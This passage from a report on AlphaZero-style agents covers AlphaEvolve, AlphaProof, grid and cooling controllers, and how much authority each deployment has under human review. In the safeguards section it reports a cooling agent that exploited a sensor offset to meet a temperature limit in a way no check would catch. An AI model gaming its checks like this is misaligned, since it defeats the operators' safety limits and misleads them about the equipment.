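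The laptop search works so well because its designers knew how to recognize progress in sorting. AlphaDev had to learn this from play, and the same agent could also write sorts for inputs of varying length and code for decoding data. For short branch-free sorts, though, AlphaDev used a lot of computation to find programs that a well-designed conventional search finds quickly.

### What happened to the LLVM code

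The code was still in LLVM's sorting file in a version from January 2025 or later. LLVM now has a function for the swap move, with a comment that two of its three inputs must already be in order. The sort for three numbers uses it once and the sort for five uses it three times. This fits the five-number program that Mankowitz and colleagues chose to translate. They chose one with 43 instructions over AlphaDev's shortest, which has 42, because it led to more efficient C++.

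LLVM uses the branch-free functions only for ordinary numbers in a standard ascending or descending sort. It still uses the older functions with branches for everything else, such as text.

LLVM's developers have since reorganized the code around these functions. They withdrew one of these changes because it seemed to slow down small sorts, then restored it in October 2024 because it had also fixed an earlier slowdown, as Klauser (2024) explains in *Reapply "[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*.

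The instruction that AlphaDev saved may be lost when the code is translated into C++, because the compiler chooses the final instructions. In March 2024, Ashouri (2024) proposed a rewrite, *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, that would make the compiled sort for three numbers one `mov` instruction shorter. The later version of the file does not include this change.

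## What changes when a language model proposes the moves?

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a purpose-built game and a network trained from scratch to play it. Since 2024, Google DeepMind has relied more and more on general language models to propose solutions, with a separate program to check or score them. Its most widely used system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve needs no training for a new problem and has no tree search, so it resembles AlphaZero only slightly. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, still learns and plans largely as AlphaZero does.

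### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve starts with a working piece of code and looks for better versions of it. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, list what a user must supply. One input is a seed program, which solves the problem but may do so badly, with marks around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The other is an evaluator, a script that compiles, tests and scores each new version. The user also describes the problem in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains the loop that follows:

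1. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes to the code. A fast version of Gemini supplies a wide range of ideas, and a more powerful one supplies better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The programs that score well go into the database, and later prompts draw on them.

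If the database kept only the best program, the search could get stuck refining one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two standard remedies. Island methods run several populations that evolve mostly separately. MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher.

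Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, traces the basic idea to FunSearch, a 2023 DeepMind program. FunSearch evolved single functions, while AlphaEvolve can change whole codebases. The method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### What it keeps from AlphaTensor and what it drops

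Like AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve produces many candidates and uses an automatic score to choose which to build on. A bad suggestion from Gemini wastes only one attempt, as long as the evaluator catches it.

AlphaTensor had to discover good moves through a week of training, whereas AlphaEvolve gets its moves from Gemini, which has already learned a lot about programming from text and code that people wrote. Gemini's weights stay the same throughout the search, so AlphaEvolve keeps whatever it learns about a problem in its database of programs. AlphaEvolve has no value network to estimate how promising an unfinished solution is, and it doesn't explore a tree of future moves.

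Like the simple rivals of AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, AlphaEvolve does well by starting from a correct solution and changing it. Those rivals, flip-graph searches and DeepMind's own random program search, made random changes, but a language model can make a large change for a reason. AlphaEvolve found its method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications by rewriting a program that searches for such methods, and the improvements took 15 successive edits.

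Setting up a new problem can be much quicker than designing a new game. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and set up most of the experiments within hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

Scientific problems can take far longer. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The mathematical problems probably went faster because most of them have an obvious score, such as the number of spheres that fit around another sphere. For other problems, someone has to decide what to measure. The online retailer Coolblue, for example, used AlphaEvolve to improve its sales forecasts. Its evaluator combined accuracy over the first 7 days with accuracy over all 28, and added a strict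 penalty for forecasts that were too low, since these leave the shop short of stock. After about 200 rounds, the forecast error fell by more than 5%.

### AlphaEvolve at Google and elsewhere

AlphaEvolve's largest reported saving comes from Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025. It is ordinary code that engineers can read and debug, and it runs without AlphaEvolve or any language model.

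AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices. It made the change in Verilog, the language chip designers already use, and the new circuit had to pass checks that its answers were still correct. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean says that a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit from AlphaEvolve is now part of the next generation of TPUs. This may be the same circuit. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much time or power it saves.

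The 2026 account adds several uses in Google's software:

- In the Spanner database, AlphaEvolve cut write amplification by 20%. This is the ratio of the data actually written to storage to the data a user asked to write.
- It found better rules for deciding what to discard from a cache, a small store of quickly available data. This took two days, compared with months of concentrated human work before.
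- It suggested compiler strategies that make software take up nearly 9% less storage.

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers from December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and to all cloud customers from July 2026. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%, even though it had already optimized them heavily.

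People normally decide whether to use the result. The director of engineering at JetBrains, a software company, says its engineers still choose the benchmark, review the code and decide whether to release it.

### Speeding up the training of later models

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, which Google trains on TPUs. AlphaEvolve has improved both the training code and the chips, so it helps produce the models that its later versions will use. AlphaChip had already used reinforcement learning to design TPU layouts, but it doesn't run on Gemini, so improvements to Gemini don't make it better.

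In the best-measured case, AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel is a routine that carries out a single basic operation on a chip. This one divides a matrix multiplication that is too big to do all at once into smaller pieces, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide it.

The two percentages differ because the kernel takes up only a small part of training time. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23). If that saves 1% overall, the kernel accounted for roughly 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. AlphaEvolve also sped up one implementation of FlashAttention, another routine used in language models, by up to 32.5%, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how this affected total training time.

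A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it is a weak feedback loop. If each generation of Gemini trained 1% faster than the last, halving the training time would take 69 generations. The 0.7% saving in data centers adds a little more, though it covers all of Google's computing, not only AI.

These figures are a lower limit, however. They date from May 2025 and leave out the effect of the new TPU circuits. They also leave out savings in engineers' time, which could matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments, so a team can try many more ideas. Klarna's result suggests that other training code can have much more room for improvement than Gemini's did, perhaps because fewer engineers had worked on it. Nobody has published a measurement of how much better AlphaEvolve becomes when it helps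 train its own successor.

### AlphaProof and the game of proving theorems

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a proof is a computer program and a compiler checks every step. The steps are called tactics. Google DeepMind has not released AlphaProof's code, but Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a much smaller open system that closely follows its search. They describe the game like this:

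- The state is a list of goals, meaning statements that remain to be proved.
- A move is one tactic. Lean either rejects it or applies it and returns the goals that are left.
- The game ends when no goals are left. The reward is minus the depth of the proof, so shorter proofs score higher.

Suppose we want to prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every n. The induction tactic splits this into two goals: proving the formula for the first number, and proving that if it holds for some number, it also holds for the next. The search can work on these goals separately, but the proof needs both. The longest branch determines the reward. If the first goal takes one more tactic and the second takes three, the proof has depth 4, counting the induction tactic, and the reward is −4.

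AlphaProof's tree contains what *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AND nodes, where every branch has to succeed. At other nodes, one good tactic is enough. Because a tactic is a piece of text, there are far too many to list, so AlphaProof samples them from a language model, much as AlphaTensor samples its moves. Unlike a chess program, which has to commit to one move at a time, AlphaProof runs a single search for each theorem, so it can return to an earlier state and sample more tactics there.

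The language model first learns to imitate proofs that people have written in Lean. Too few of these exist to train a strong prover, so Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A wrong translation can still be useful for training, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. Every proof that Lean accepts then becomes training material, as games did for AlphaZero.

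Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, also describe how AlphaProof tackles the hardest problems by generating millions of variants of each one and training on them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) notes that people translated the problems into Lean and that some solutions took up to three days. Contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours each.

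| | AlphaTensor | AlphaProof | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | Subtract a rank-one tensor | Apply a tactic | Edit a program |
| What proposes it | A network trained for the game | A language model trained further on proofs | A general language model |
| How the search works | Tree search | Tree search with AND nodes | A population of good programs |
| What decides success | The board reaches zero | Lean accepts the proof | The user's evaluator gives a high score |

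### Do language models still need AlphaProof?

General language models soon became strong provers without AlphaZero's search. Kripner and Straka's system proved 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of olympiad and undergraduate mathematics, with 16 attempts at each. Seed-Prover, which is built on a large language model and relies heavily on feedback from Lean, proved 99.6%. But we can infer little about tree search from this comparison, since Kripner and Straka used a small model and less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. They consider it an open question which approach works better with the same amount of computing.

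*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test. The basic agent runs several copies of Gemini, each of which writes a proof in Lean, reads the compiler's error messages and tries again. The full agent can also call AlphaProof to fill gaps, and it keeps a population of partial proofs, much as AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs.

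Evolutionary search requires a way to tell which failed proofs are promising, but Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. A second Gemini model therefore compares the partial proofs and gives them Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. A formula from the same family as AlphaZero's selection rule then determines which to develop next.

The full agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. The basic agent then solved the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the harder ones. AlphaProof and the evolutionary search therefore seem to have saved money without being essential.

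The test was also slightly unfair to the basic agent, because the researchers ran that agent only on problems the full agent had already solved. It had no chance to solve one the full agent had missed. Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that simple loops around language models are replacing specialized trained systems.

### New games for AlphaZero and MuZero

Researchers still build games for AlphaZero and MuZero, mostly for narrow problems in which each move is small and a program can check the result. *Unitary Synthesis with AlphaZero via Dynamic Circuits* (Valcarce, Grivet and Sangouard, 2025) makes a game of designing quantum circuits, which carry out an operation as a series of simple steps called gates. The player starts with an empty circuit and adds one gate per move. The state is a matrix that combines the circuit so far with the inverse of the target operation. It becomes the identity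 matrix when the circuit is right, much as AlphaTensor's board becomes zero. The reward is 1 for a match to within 0.001 and 0 otherwise.

With such a strict reward, an untrained agent would almost never succeed. The researchers made practice targets from random circuits, which guarantees that a solution exists, and increased their average length from 5 gates to 30. Training took two to four and a half days on two graphics chips. For several standard operations, the agent then found circuits in seconds, and almost all of them used the smallest known number of T gates, the kind that takes the most resources to run. The method has worked only on up to three qubits plus one helper qubit. Synthetiq, a competing method based on simulated annealing, is also fast, but it does not account for which qubits a particular machine can connect.

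In *PolarZero*, Hong, Rini and Barletta (2025) applied a variant of AlphaZero to polar codes, which protect messages against noise. These codes are built from a small grid of zeros and ones called a kernel. Each move flips one bit of the kernel, and the reward is higher when the resulting code takes less work to decode. A 16×16 kernel has 2^256 possible versions. The agent found one that needs 17% less decoding work than a handcrafted kernel with the same error exponent, which measures how quickly errors disappear as the code gets longer.

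MuZero's learned model is useful when the real rules are slow to apply, as in branch-and-bound. This is the standard method for planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The solver first ignores that requirement. If the best answer uses 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3, and solves each. It discards any case that cannot beat the best whole-number solution so far. Usually many quantities are fractional, and choosing the wrong one to split on can make the tree of cases far larger.

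Strang, Alès and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Branch-and-Bound*, trained a version of MuZero to choose how a solver splits a problem, with a reward of −1 for every split. Each real split requires solving two new problems, so the agent plans with a learned model that predicts only what it needs, such as how large the rest of the search tree will be. The agent beat earlier learned methods on four standard benchmarks. A bad choice can waste time but can't produce a wrong answer, because the solver stops only when it has proved its solution is the best possible.

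## What happens when such an agent controls live equipment?

Most of the agents described so far delivered a design, proof or program that somebody could check before using it. MuZero-RC makes its choices while the encoder is running, but the worst it can produce is a bad video file. With physical equipment, a bad choice can do damage before anyone reviews it. The US Air Force let a version of MuZero run a spy plane's radar for one flight in 2020. AlphaZero-style agents have done well at running simulated power grids, but there is no public record of one operating equipment on a real grid. The longest experience comes from Google's data centers, where by 2018 a learned controller that didn't use tree search was running the cooling directly.

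### ARTUµ on a U-2 spy plane

On December 15, 2020, a U-2 took off from Beale Air Force Base in California with a program called ARTUµ doing part of the pilot's job. The Air Force's U-2 Federal Laboratory had developed the program from an open-source version of MuZero, without DeepMind's involvement. The Washington Times (2020) quoted an Air Force announcement that the service had modified "μZero gaming algorithms" to operate the radar.

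The U.S. Air Force press release *AI Copilot* describes a reconnaissance flight during a simulated missile strike. ARTUµ controlled the plane's sensors and handled tactical navigation. The pilot flew the aircraft, so any route ARTUµ chose presumably took effect only if the pilot followed it. ARTUµ's main task was to find enemy launchers, while the pilot watched for threatening aircraft. They had to divide the use of one radar between these tasks.

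ARTUµ had trained on more than half a million simulated runs, and its opponent in the exercise was another computer program. The crew handed ARTUµ control of the sensors after takeoff. The Air Force's release does not describe how the pilot could take back the radar, or who would decide if the pilot and ARTUµ disagreed. It also does not specify whether ARTUµ ran a tree search in flight or used only its trained policy, as MuZero-RC did in tests.

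Air Force officials told The Washington Times that ARTUµ had served as "mission commander", but the program had less authority than that title suggests. It could not steer the plane, and the U-2 carries no weapons. The Air Force reported that the pilot and program achieved the mission's objectives, but gave no figures, such as how many launchers they found or how well a pilot would have done alone. The flight is good evidence that engineers can adapt MuZero's method to a real radar, but it shows very little about how well the method would work against a real enemy.

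### Relieving overloaded power lines

Electricity spreads over every path between power plants and customers, so one line can overload while others have spare capacity. If the overload lasts, automatic protection disconnects the line. Its power then moves to the remaining lines, which may also overload, and the cascade can end in a blackout.

Grid operators usually respond by redispatching, which means paying some power plants to produce less and others to produce more, or by curtailing wind and solar power. It is cheaper to change the connections inside a substation, where lines, generators and customers meet. Suppose a substation has two busbars, the metal bars to which everything connects. Moving some connections to the second bar separates them from the rest, so power takes a different route. Engineers call the pattern of connections the grid's topology.

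RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, started a contest called Learning to Run a Power Network, which was held yearly from 2019 to 2023. Contestants' programs had to keep a simulated grid working. The Vienna company enliteAI won in 2022 with an agent based on AlphaZero. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent.

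The agent observes the load on every line, the current connections, and the actual and forecast generation and demand. It can act every five minutes, but does so only when a line is above 98% of its capacity. At other times, a simple rule returns the grid to its default topology.

Each move rearranges the connections of one line or one substation. The contest grid has 118 substations and 72,958 possible moves. That was too many for the researchers' hardware, so they kept the 2,000 moves that a brute-force search had picked most often. The reward penalizes the total overload on the lines.

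Dorfer and colleagues also replaced AlphaZero's value network with a formula, which assumes that the current reward r will simply continue:

v = r + γr + γ²r + … ≈ r / (1 − γ)

γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, v is about ten times the current reward. The assumption is reasonable because a grid rarely changes much within a few five-minute steps, and a learned value network did worse on the hardware they had. They also stopped each search once it found enough ways back to a safe state. This let them train on 64 processor cores and one graphics chip, a tiny fraction of what AlphaZero used.

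They tested the agent on 520 simulated weeks, in which lines failed at random:

| Method | Time steps survived | Redispatching and curtailment (average MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 19.2% | 0 |
| Redispatching and curtailment only | 74.5% | 989 |
| Test all 2,000 moves one step ahead | 61.1% | 0 |
| Trained policy alone | 50.4% | 0 |
| Policy's best 25 moves, tested one step ahead | 65.3% | 0 |
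| Full tree search, with knowledge of the future | 76.9% | 0 |
| Policy's best 5 moves, combined with redispatching | 82.1% | 396 |

The combined method, which used tree search only in training, kept the grid running longest and needed 60% less redispatching and curtailment. The policy alone did worse than brute force, so testing its suggestions in a simulator before acting was essential. The result for full tree search is an upper limit, because that version had access to future demand and failures, which no real operator has.

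AlphaZero-style agents also came third in the 2021 contest, but the 2023 winners used versions of proximal policy optimization, the method behind AlphaChip. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches on a small grid with 14 substations. The best AlphaZero agent survived 98.43% of a four-week test on average, against 91.80% for the best rival, but it needed about 40 million training steps and the rival needed about 100,000.

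Much of the AlphaZero agent's advantage came from switching to a reward that depends only on whether the grid stays up. With the reward from Dorfer and colleagues' design, the agent survived only 92.83% of the test, about the same as the rival.

The enliteAI team also tested its agent's plans against wrong forecasts. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023), the agent planned a day's switching, and the team then changed the wind farms' output. In some tests, all wind farms produced 10% more or less than forecast. In others, output rose by 25% in one half of the grid and fell by 25% in the other. More than three quarters of the planned actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made overloads far worse than doing nothing would have. These failures were more common and often more severe than with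 accurate forecasts.

### How close are grid agents to a real control room?

Fuxjäger and colleagues built a prototype assistant for grid operators and did not propose letting their agent switch a real grid by itself. When a line is about to overload, the assistant searches for solutions and shows the operator a ranked list in under three seconds. The operator can test each option in a simulator and must confirm one before anything happens. Even so, the researchers wrote that there was "still a long way to a real control room".

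By 2026 the work involved grid operators more closely but had not reached live control. EnliteAI, RTE and the Dutch grid operator TenneT are partners in a European project to develop an open-source assistant called AINETUS. Bessa's *AINETUS* (2026) lists several kinds of reinforcement learning agent among the assistant's components, but identifies none as based on AlphaZero. The partners planned to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, and the project runs until March 2027. LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts the software, still gives its stage as "Sandbox" on its *AINETUS* web page and describes agents that advise operators. The project's long-term vision does include full control by AI, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

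Some operators already use software to suggest topology changes, but it mostly relies on conventional calculation. TenneT's tool, GridOptions, tests possible topologies with fast power-flow calculations. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool showed simple changes could reduce congestion by 10–20%. GridOptions covers only eight substations and is too slow for anything but planning the next day.

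*Network Topology Optimisation*, a late-2025 review by Britain's grid operator, NESO, reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry. It found such tools partly in operation at 13 grid operators, but only for tests or limited control-room support, with no links to the systems that operate the equipment. Only a few operators had begun to use machine learning. NESO itself did not plan to make a complete tool part of normal operations until 2036.

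AI acts directly in at least one grid control room, but on a different task. In 2025 Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, introduced an "autopilot" that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, chooses the cheapest offers of extra or reduced power, and activates them automatically. Swissgrid (2026) says that an earlier version only gave recommendations, which operators rarely used, partly because using them took too much time. The autopilot does not switch lines or substations, and Swissgrid does not describe it as a tree-search agent.

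### Cooling data centers and other buildings

In 2016 DeepMind and Google gave Google's data-center operators a system that recommended cooling settings, but the operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which changed the settings itself.

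Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks, which predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met the safety limits. Energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Some of the reduction may reflect other changes at the data centers, since the comparison is with past performance.

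*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public description would also fit an older technique called predictive control. But it probably was reinforcement learning. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, write that their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one in the data centers.

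They tested that algorithm with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-control systems, at a university campus and at a site with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both sites had chillers, which cool water for the air conditioning, and towers that release the heat outdoors. A controller with fixed rules normally ran this equipment.

The agent received 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flow and which machines were running. It controlled 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps in use. Its reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run, because each could switch on or off at most once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

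The researchers had no accurate simulator, so the agent learned from the real buildings, which supplied about 300 examples a day. The existing records were much less useful than they looked because the ordinary controller had rarely varied its settings. Networks trained on those records tended to give the settings little weight and base their predictions on conditions such as demand. The researchers eventually trained only on data from periods when the agent was in control, even though they had about ten times as much from the ordinary controller. To gather varied data while people occupied the buildings, the agent used 5% of its decisions to try settings that looked promising but uncertain.

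Over three months at each site, the agent and the ordinary controller took turns, usually on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. The agent used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. This is better evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison, and the savings were measured against a controller that Trane had already tuned. But savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, and both trials ran in seasons of changing weather, so savings over a full year might differ.

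### How the safeguards work

In these cooling systems, an action must pass several checks before it reaches the equipment, and control can return to the ordinary controller afterward.

1. **Permitted ranges.** Luo and colleagues' agent considers up to 100,000 combinations of settings at each step, all of which obey 59 rules. At one site, for example, the chilled water must be between 40 and 52°F. The agent cannot choose anything outside these rules. Google also kept its system within a deliberately narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.
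2. **Uncertainty limits.** Another 24 rules apply to the results of an action, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. Ten neural networks predict each result, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit u, the agent keeps an action only if μ + σ ≤ u, where μ is the average prediction and σ is the standard deviation of the ten. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F. The action passes if σ is 0.3 but fails if σ is 0.8.
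3. **Independent checking.** Google's system checks the chosen action against a list of limits from the data center's operators. The local control system then checks it again against its own limits. In the commercial buildings, the building-management system could also change an unsafe action. These local checks don't depend on the agent's neural networks, so a bad prediction can't switch them off.
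4. **Return to the ordinary controller.** Google's system monitors the equipment continuously and falls back to a neutral state if it breaks a safety limit. It makes the change gradually, to avoid a sudden jolt to the equipment, and operators can take over at any time. In the commercial buildings, control returned automatically if the agent broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. DeepMind's team and Trane could also switch it off, and only a person at Trane's end could switch it on again.

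The uncertainty limits reduce risk but can't guarantee a safe result, since all ten networks may be wrong in the same way. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the agent kept within the 24 limits about as often as the ordinary controller. Some of those limits were too tight for either to meet.

The rules were hard to write. Building managers can usually recognize an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list every one in advance. Some rules conflicted, which left the agent with no permitted action. Others forbade settings that the ordinary controller used routinely. Luo and colleagues had to work through these cases with Trane during the trials.

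Enforcing a limit also depends on an accurate sensor. In one case, the water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, but the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which met the limit and saved energy. This was a sensible correction if the pipe's sensor was accurate, but if it read too low, the water was warmer than the managers wanted and none of the checks would have detected it.

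### How much authority each system had

| | ARTUµ | EnliteAI's grid agent | Google's data centers | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real equipment | Yes | No, simulation only | Yes | Yes |
| What it controlled | Radar and other sensors, tactical navigation | Connections in substations | Cooling equipment | 12 cooling settings |
| Approval of each action | None described | An operator, in the proposed assistant | Automatic checks | Automatic checks |
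| Time in control | Part of one flight | None on a real grid | Many months | Three months per site, shared with the ordinary controller |

The cooling systems had the most authority in practice, because they adjusted real machines every few minutes without a person's approval. Their mistakes were also relatively easy to correct, because a building usually warms slowly enough for the ordinary controller to take over in time.

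On a power grid, returning control to the operators may come too late to prevent an outage. In the contest simulator, a line carrying more than twice its capacity disconnects immediately, and other lines can follow before the agent's next decision. Grid companies therefore have a good reason to test each switching action in a simulator first and leave the final decision to a person, at least until they can reliably identify the few actions that make an overload much worse.

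## Is it safer to hand over a design than to act directly?

Handing over a design is usually safer than acting directly, mainly because people have time to look for mistakes before using it. Artifact-producing deployments such as AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaChip deliver a finished design that has no effect until somebody decides to use it. A cooling agent is an online-acting deployment, because its choices take effect while the equipment is running. The advantage of handing over a design depends on how well people check it, and a mistake they miss can spread widely.

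### Four tests

Four questions bring out most of the difference between deployments:

- Can a person check the output before it takes effect?
- Can people undo it afterward?
- Does it change what the agent sees next?
- How many decisions take effect for each human review?

An agent's mistakes can build on one another when its actions change what it sees next. If a cooling agent lets a building get too warm, its next decision starts from a warm building, perhaps warmer than any it has learned from. AlphaTensor's next game starts from the same tensor even if it has just found a poor recipe. An agent that acts directly is also harder to test. Engineers can test a sorting program on old data, but a building's old records show only how it responded to an earlier controller's settings.

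| Output | Can people check it first? | Can they undo it? | Does it change what the agent sees next? | Decisions per human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor's recipes | Yes, completely | Yes | No | Every later use of the recipe |
| AlphaProof's proofs | Yes, with Lean | Yes | No | One proof |
| AlphaDev's sorting code | Yes, completely | Yes, with a software update | No | Trillions of runs a day |
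| AlphaChip's layouts | Yes, by measuring them | Only before manufacture | No | Every chip made from the layout |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | Yes, in a simulator | Yes, by replacing the rule | Not AlphaEvolve, but it changes what the rule sees | Every job that the rule helps to place |
| MuZero-RC's compression levels | Only the finished file | Yes, by encoding the video again | Yes, until the video ends | Every frame of many videos |
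| ARTUµ's radar commands | No check described | Sometimes, by pointing the radar again | Yes | Possibly a whole flight |
| The proposed grid assistant's actions | Yes, an operator confirms each one | Usually, unless an outage has begun | Yes | One |
| The cooling agents' settings | Automatic checks only | Usually, because buildings warm slowly | Yes | 288 a day, with no routine review |

A deployment can allow human review but make mistakes hard to correct, or the reverse. Engineers can study a chip layout for weeks, but any flaw they miss lasts as long as the chip. A cooling agent's settings take effect without anyone's approval, but a bad setting lasts only five minutes if the next decision corrects it.

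### What people can check before release

Algorithms allow the strongest check, because a proof can cover every case. Anyone can confirm one of AlphaTensor's algorithms by adding up its tensors. A wrong algorithm would fail this check, so the agent doesn't have to be reliable.

People can also read and rewrite code. Mankowitz and colleagues sent their C++ versions of AlphaDev's programs for review before the code entered LLVM's library. Somebody has to understand a program to rewrite it, but the rewritten code isn't quite the code that AlphaDev tested, so it needs its own tests.

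A chip layout doesn't come with a proof that it is good, but it goes through sign-off, the final round of checks before manufacture. Engineers confirm that signals arrive on time and that the layout follows the factory's rules, whether a person or a program produced it. AlphaChip also had to satisfy its customer, the TPU team, whose job was to deliver reliable chips and which, according to Goldie and colleagues, couldn't take unnecessary risks.

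### Proteins designed by tree search

A design can have physical effects too. In *Top-down design of protein architectures with reinforcement learning*, Lutz, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Monte Carlo tree search to design tiny hollow shells, similar to virus coats, each made of 60 copies of one protein. Their search had no neural network and learned only from the scores of the shapes it had already built.

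The search starts with a short helix, a coil of amino acids, and builds the protein by alternately adding a loop, which is a short connecting turn, and another helix of 9 to 22 amino acids. Each piece can go on either end of the chain, and the loops come from 316 groups of similar shapes. After each move, the program calculates where the other 59 copies would be and rejects the move if any of them would overlap. It scores a finished shell on properties such as how porous it is and how well neighboring copies fit together, then raises the probability of the moves that led to good scores. A protein of 100 amino acids takes about nine pieces, which allows roughly 10^17 possibilities.

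The search produces only a shape. Other programs chose amino acids for 220,000 of these shapes and predicted how each protein would fold. The researchers then selected 368 designs to make in bacteria. Of these, 208 yielded soluble protein, and only two formed the intended shells. Under an electron microscope, those shells were 10 and 13 nanometers across and closely matched their designs, with typical differences of 0.14 and 0.37 nanometers.

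The other 366 designs had also passed the computer checks, so those checks were a poor guide to which designs would work. This did little harm, because each failed design wasted only a small batch of bacteria. Lutz and colleagues had a better success rate with an easier task, filling the gap between two existing protein rings to make a disk with a hole in it. In that task, 11 of 32 designs formed particles of the right size and shape.

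The researchers then attached other proteins to the working shells. Shells carrying part of a protein that stimulates blood-vessel growth had a strong effect on human cells in the laboratory and helped stabilize newly formed vessels. Shells carrying a flu protein led mice to produce slightly more antibodies than a larger particle already in clinical trials did. The search had optimized only geometry, so nobody could have predicted these effects from its scores. But people chose which shells to make, what to attach to them, and when to try them in animals, and could have stopped at any of these stages.

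Renard, Courtot and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based reinforcement learning for protein backbone design*, gave the same task to AlphaZero. Its designs scored 1.8 to 7 times as well as the plain tree search's on five measures of structure, even though it made only 300 designs from each starting position, compared with 10,000 for the plain search. But Renard and colleagues did not choose amino acids or make any proteins. Since so few of the earlier designs worked in the laboratory, better scores are only weak evidence of better proteins.

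### Where checks before release fall short

A single review of LLVM's sorting functions covers trillions of runs a day. If the reviewers had missed a flaw, it could have reached many companies' products before anyone noticed, and a correction would help only those who installed it. Reviewers are unlikely to miss a flaw in code that sorts only a few numbers, because programmers can test every possible ordering.

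Most code can't be tested this completely. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that AlphaDev could also work on complicated logic inside large functions, and on hashing functions, which engineers judge partly by how often two different inputs produce the same hash value. Tests of such programs cover only a sample of the inputs users will give them.

Even correct code can depend on conditions that a later user doesn't know about. A programmer who used LLVM's swap-move function on inputs that weren't already partly sorted could lose a number and get no error message.

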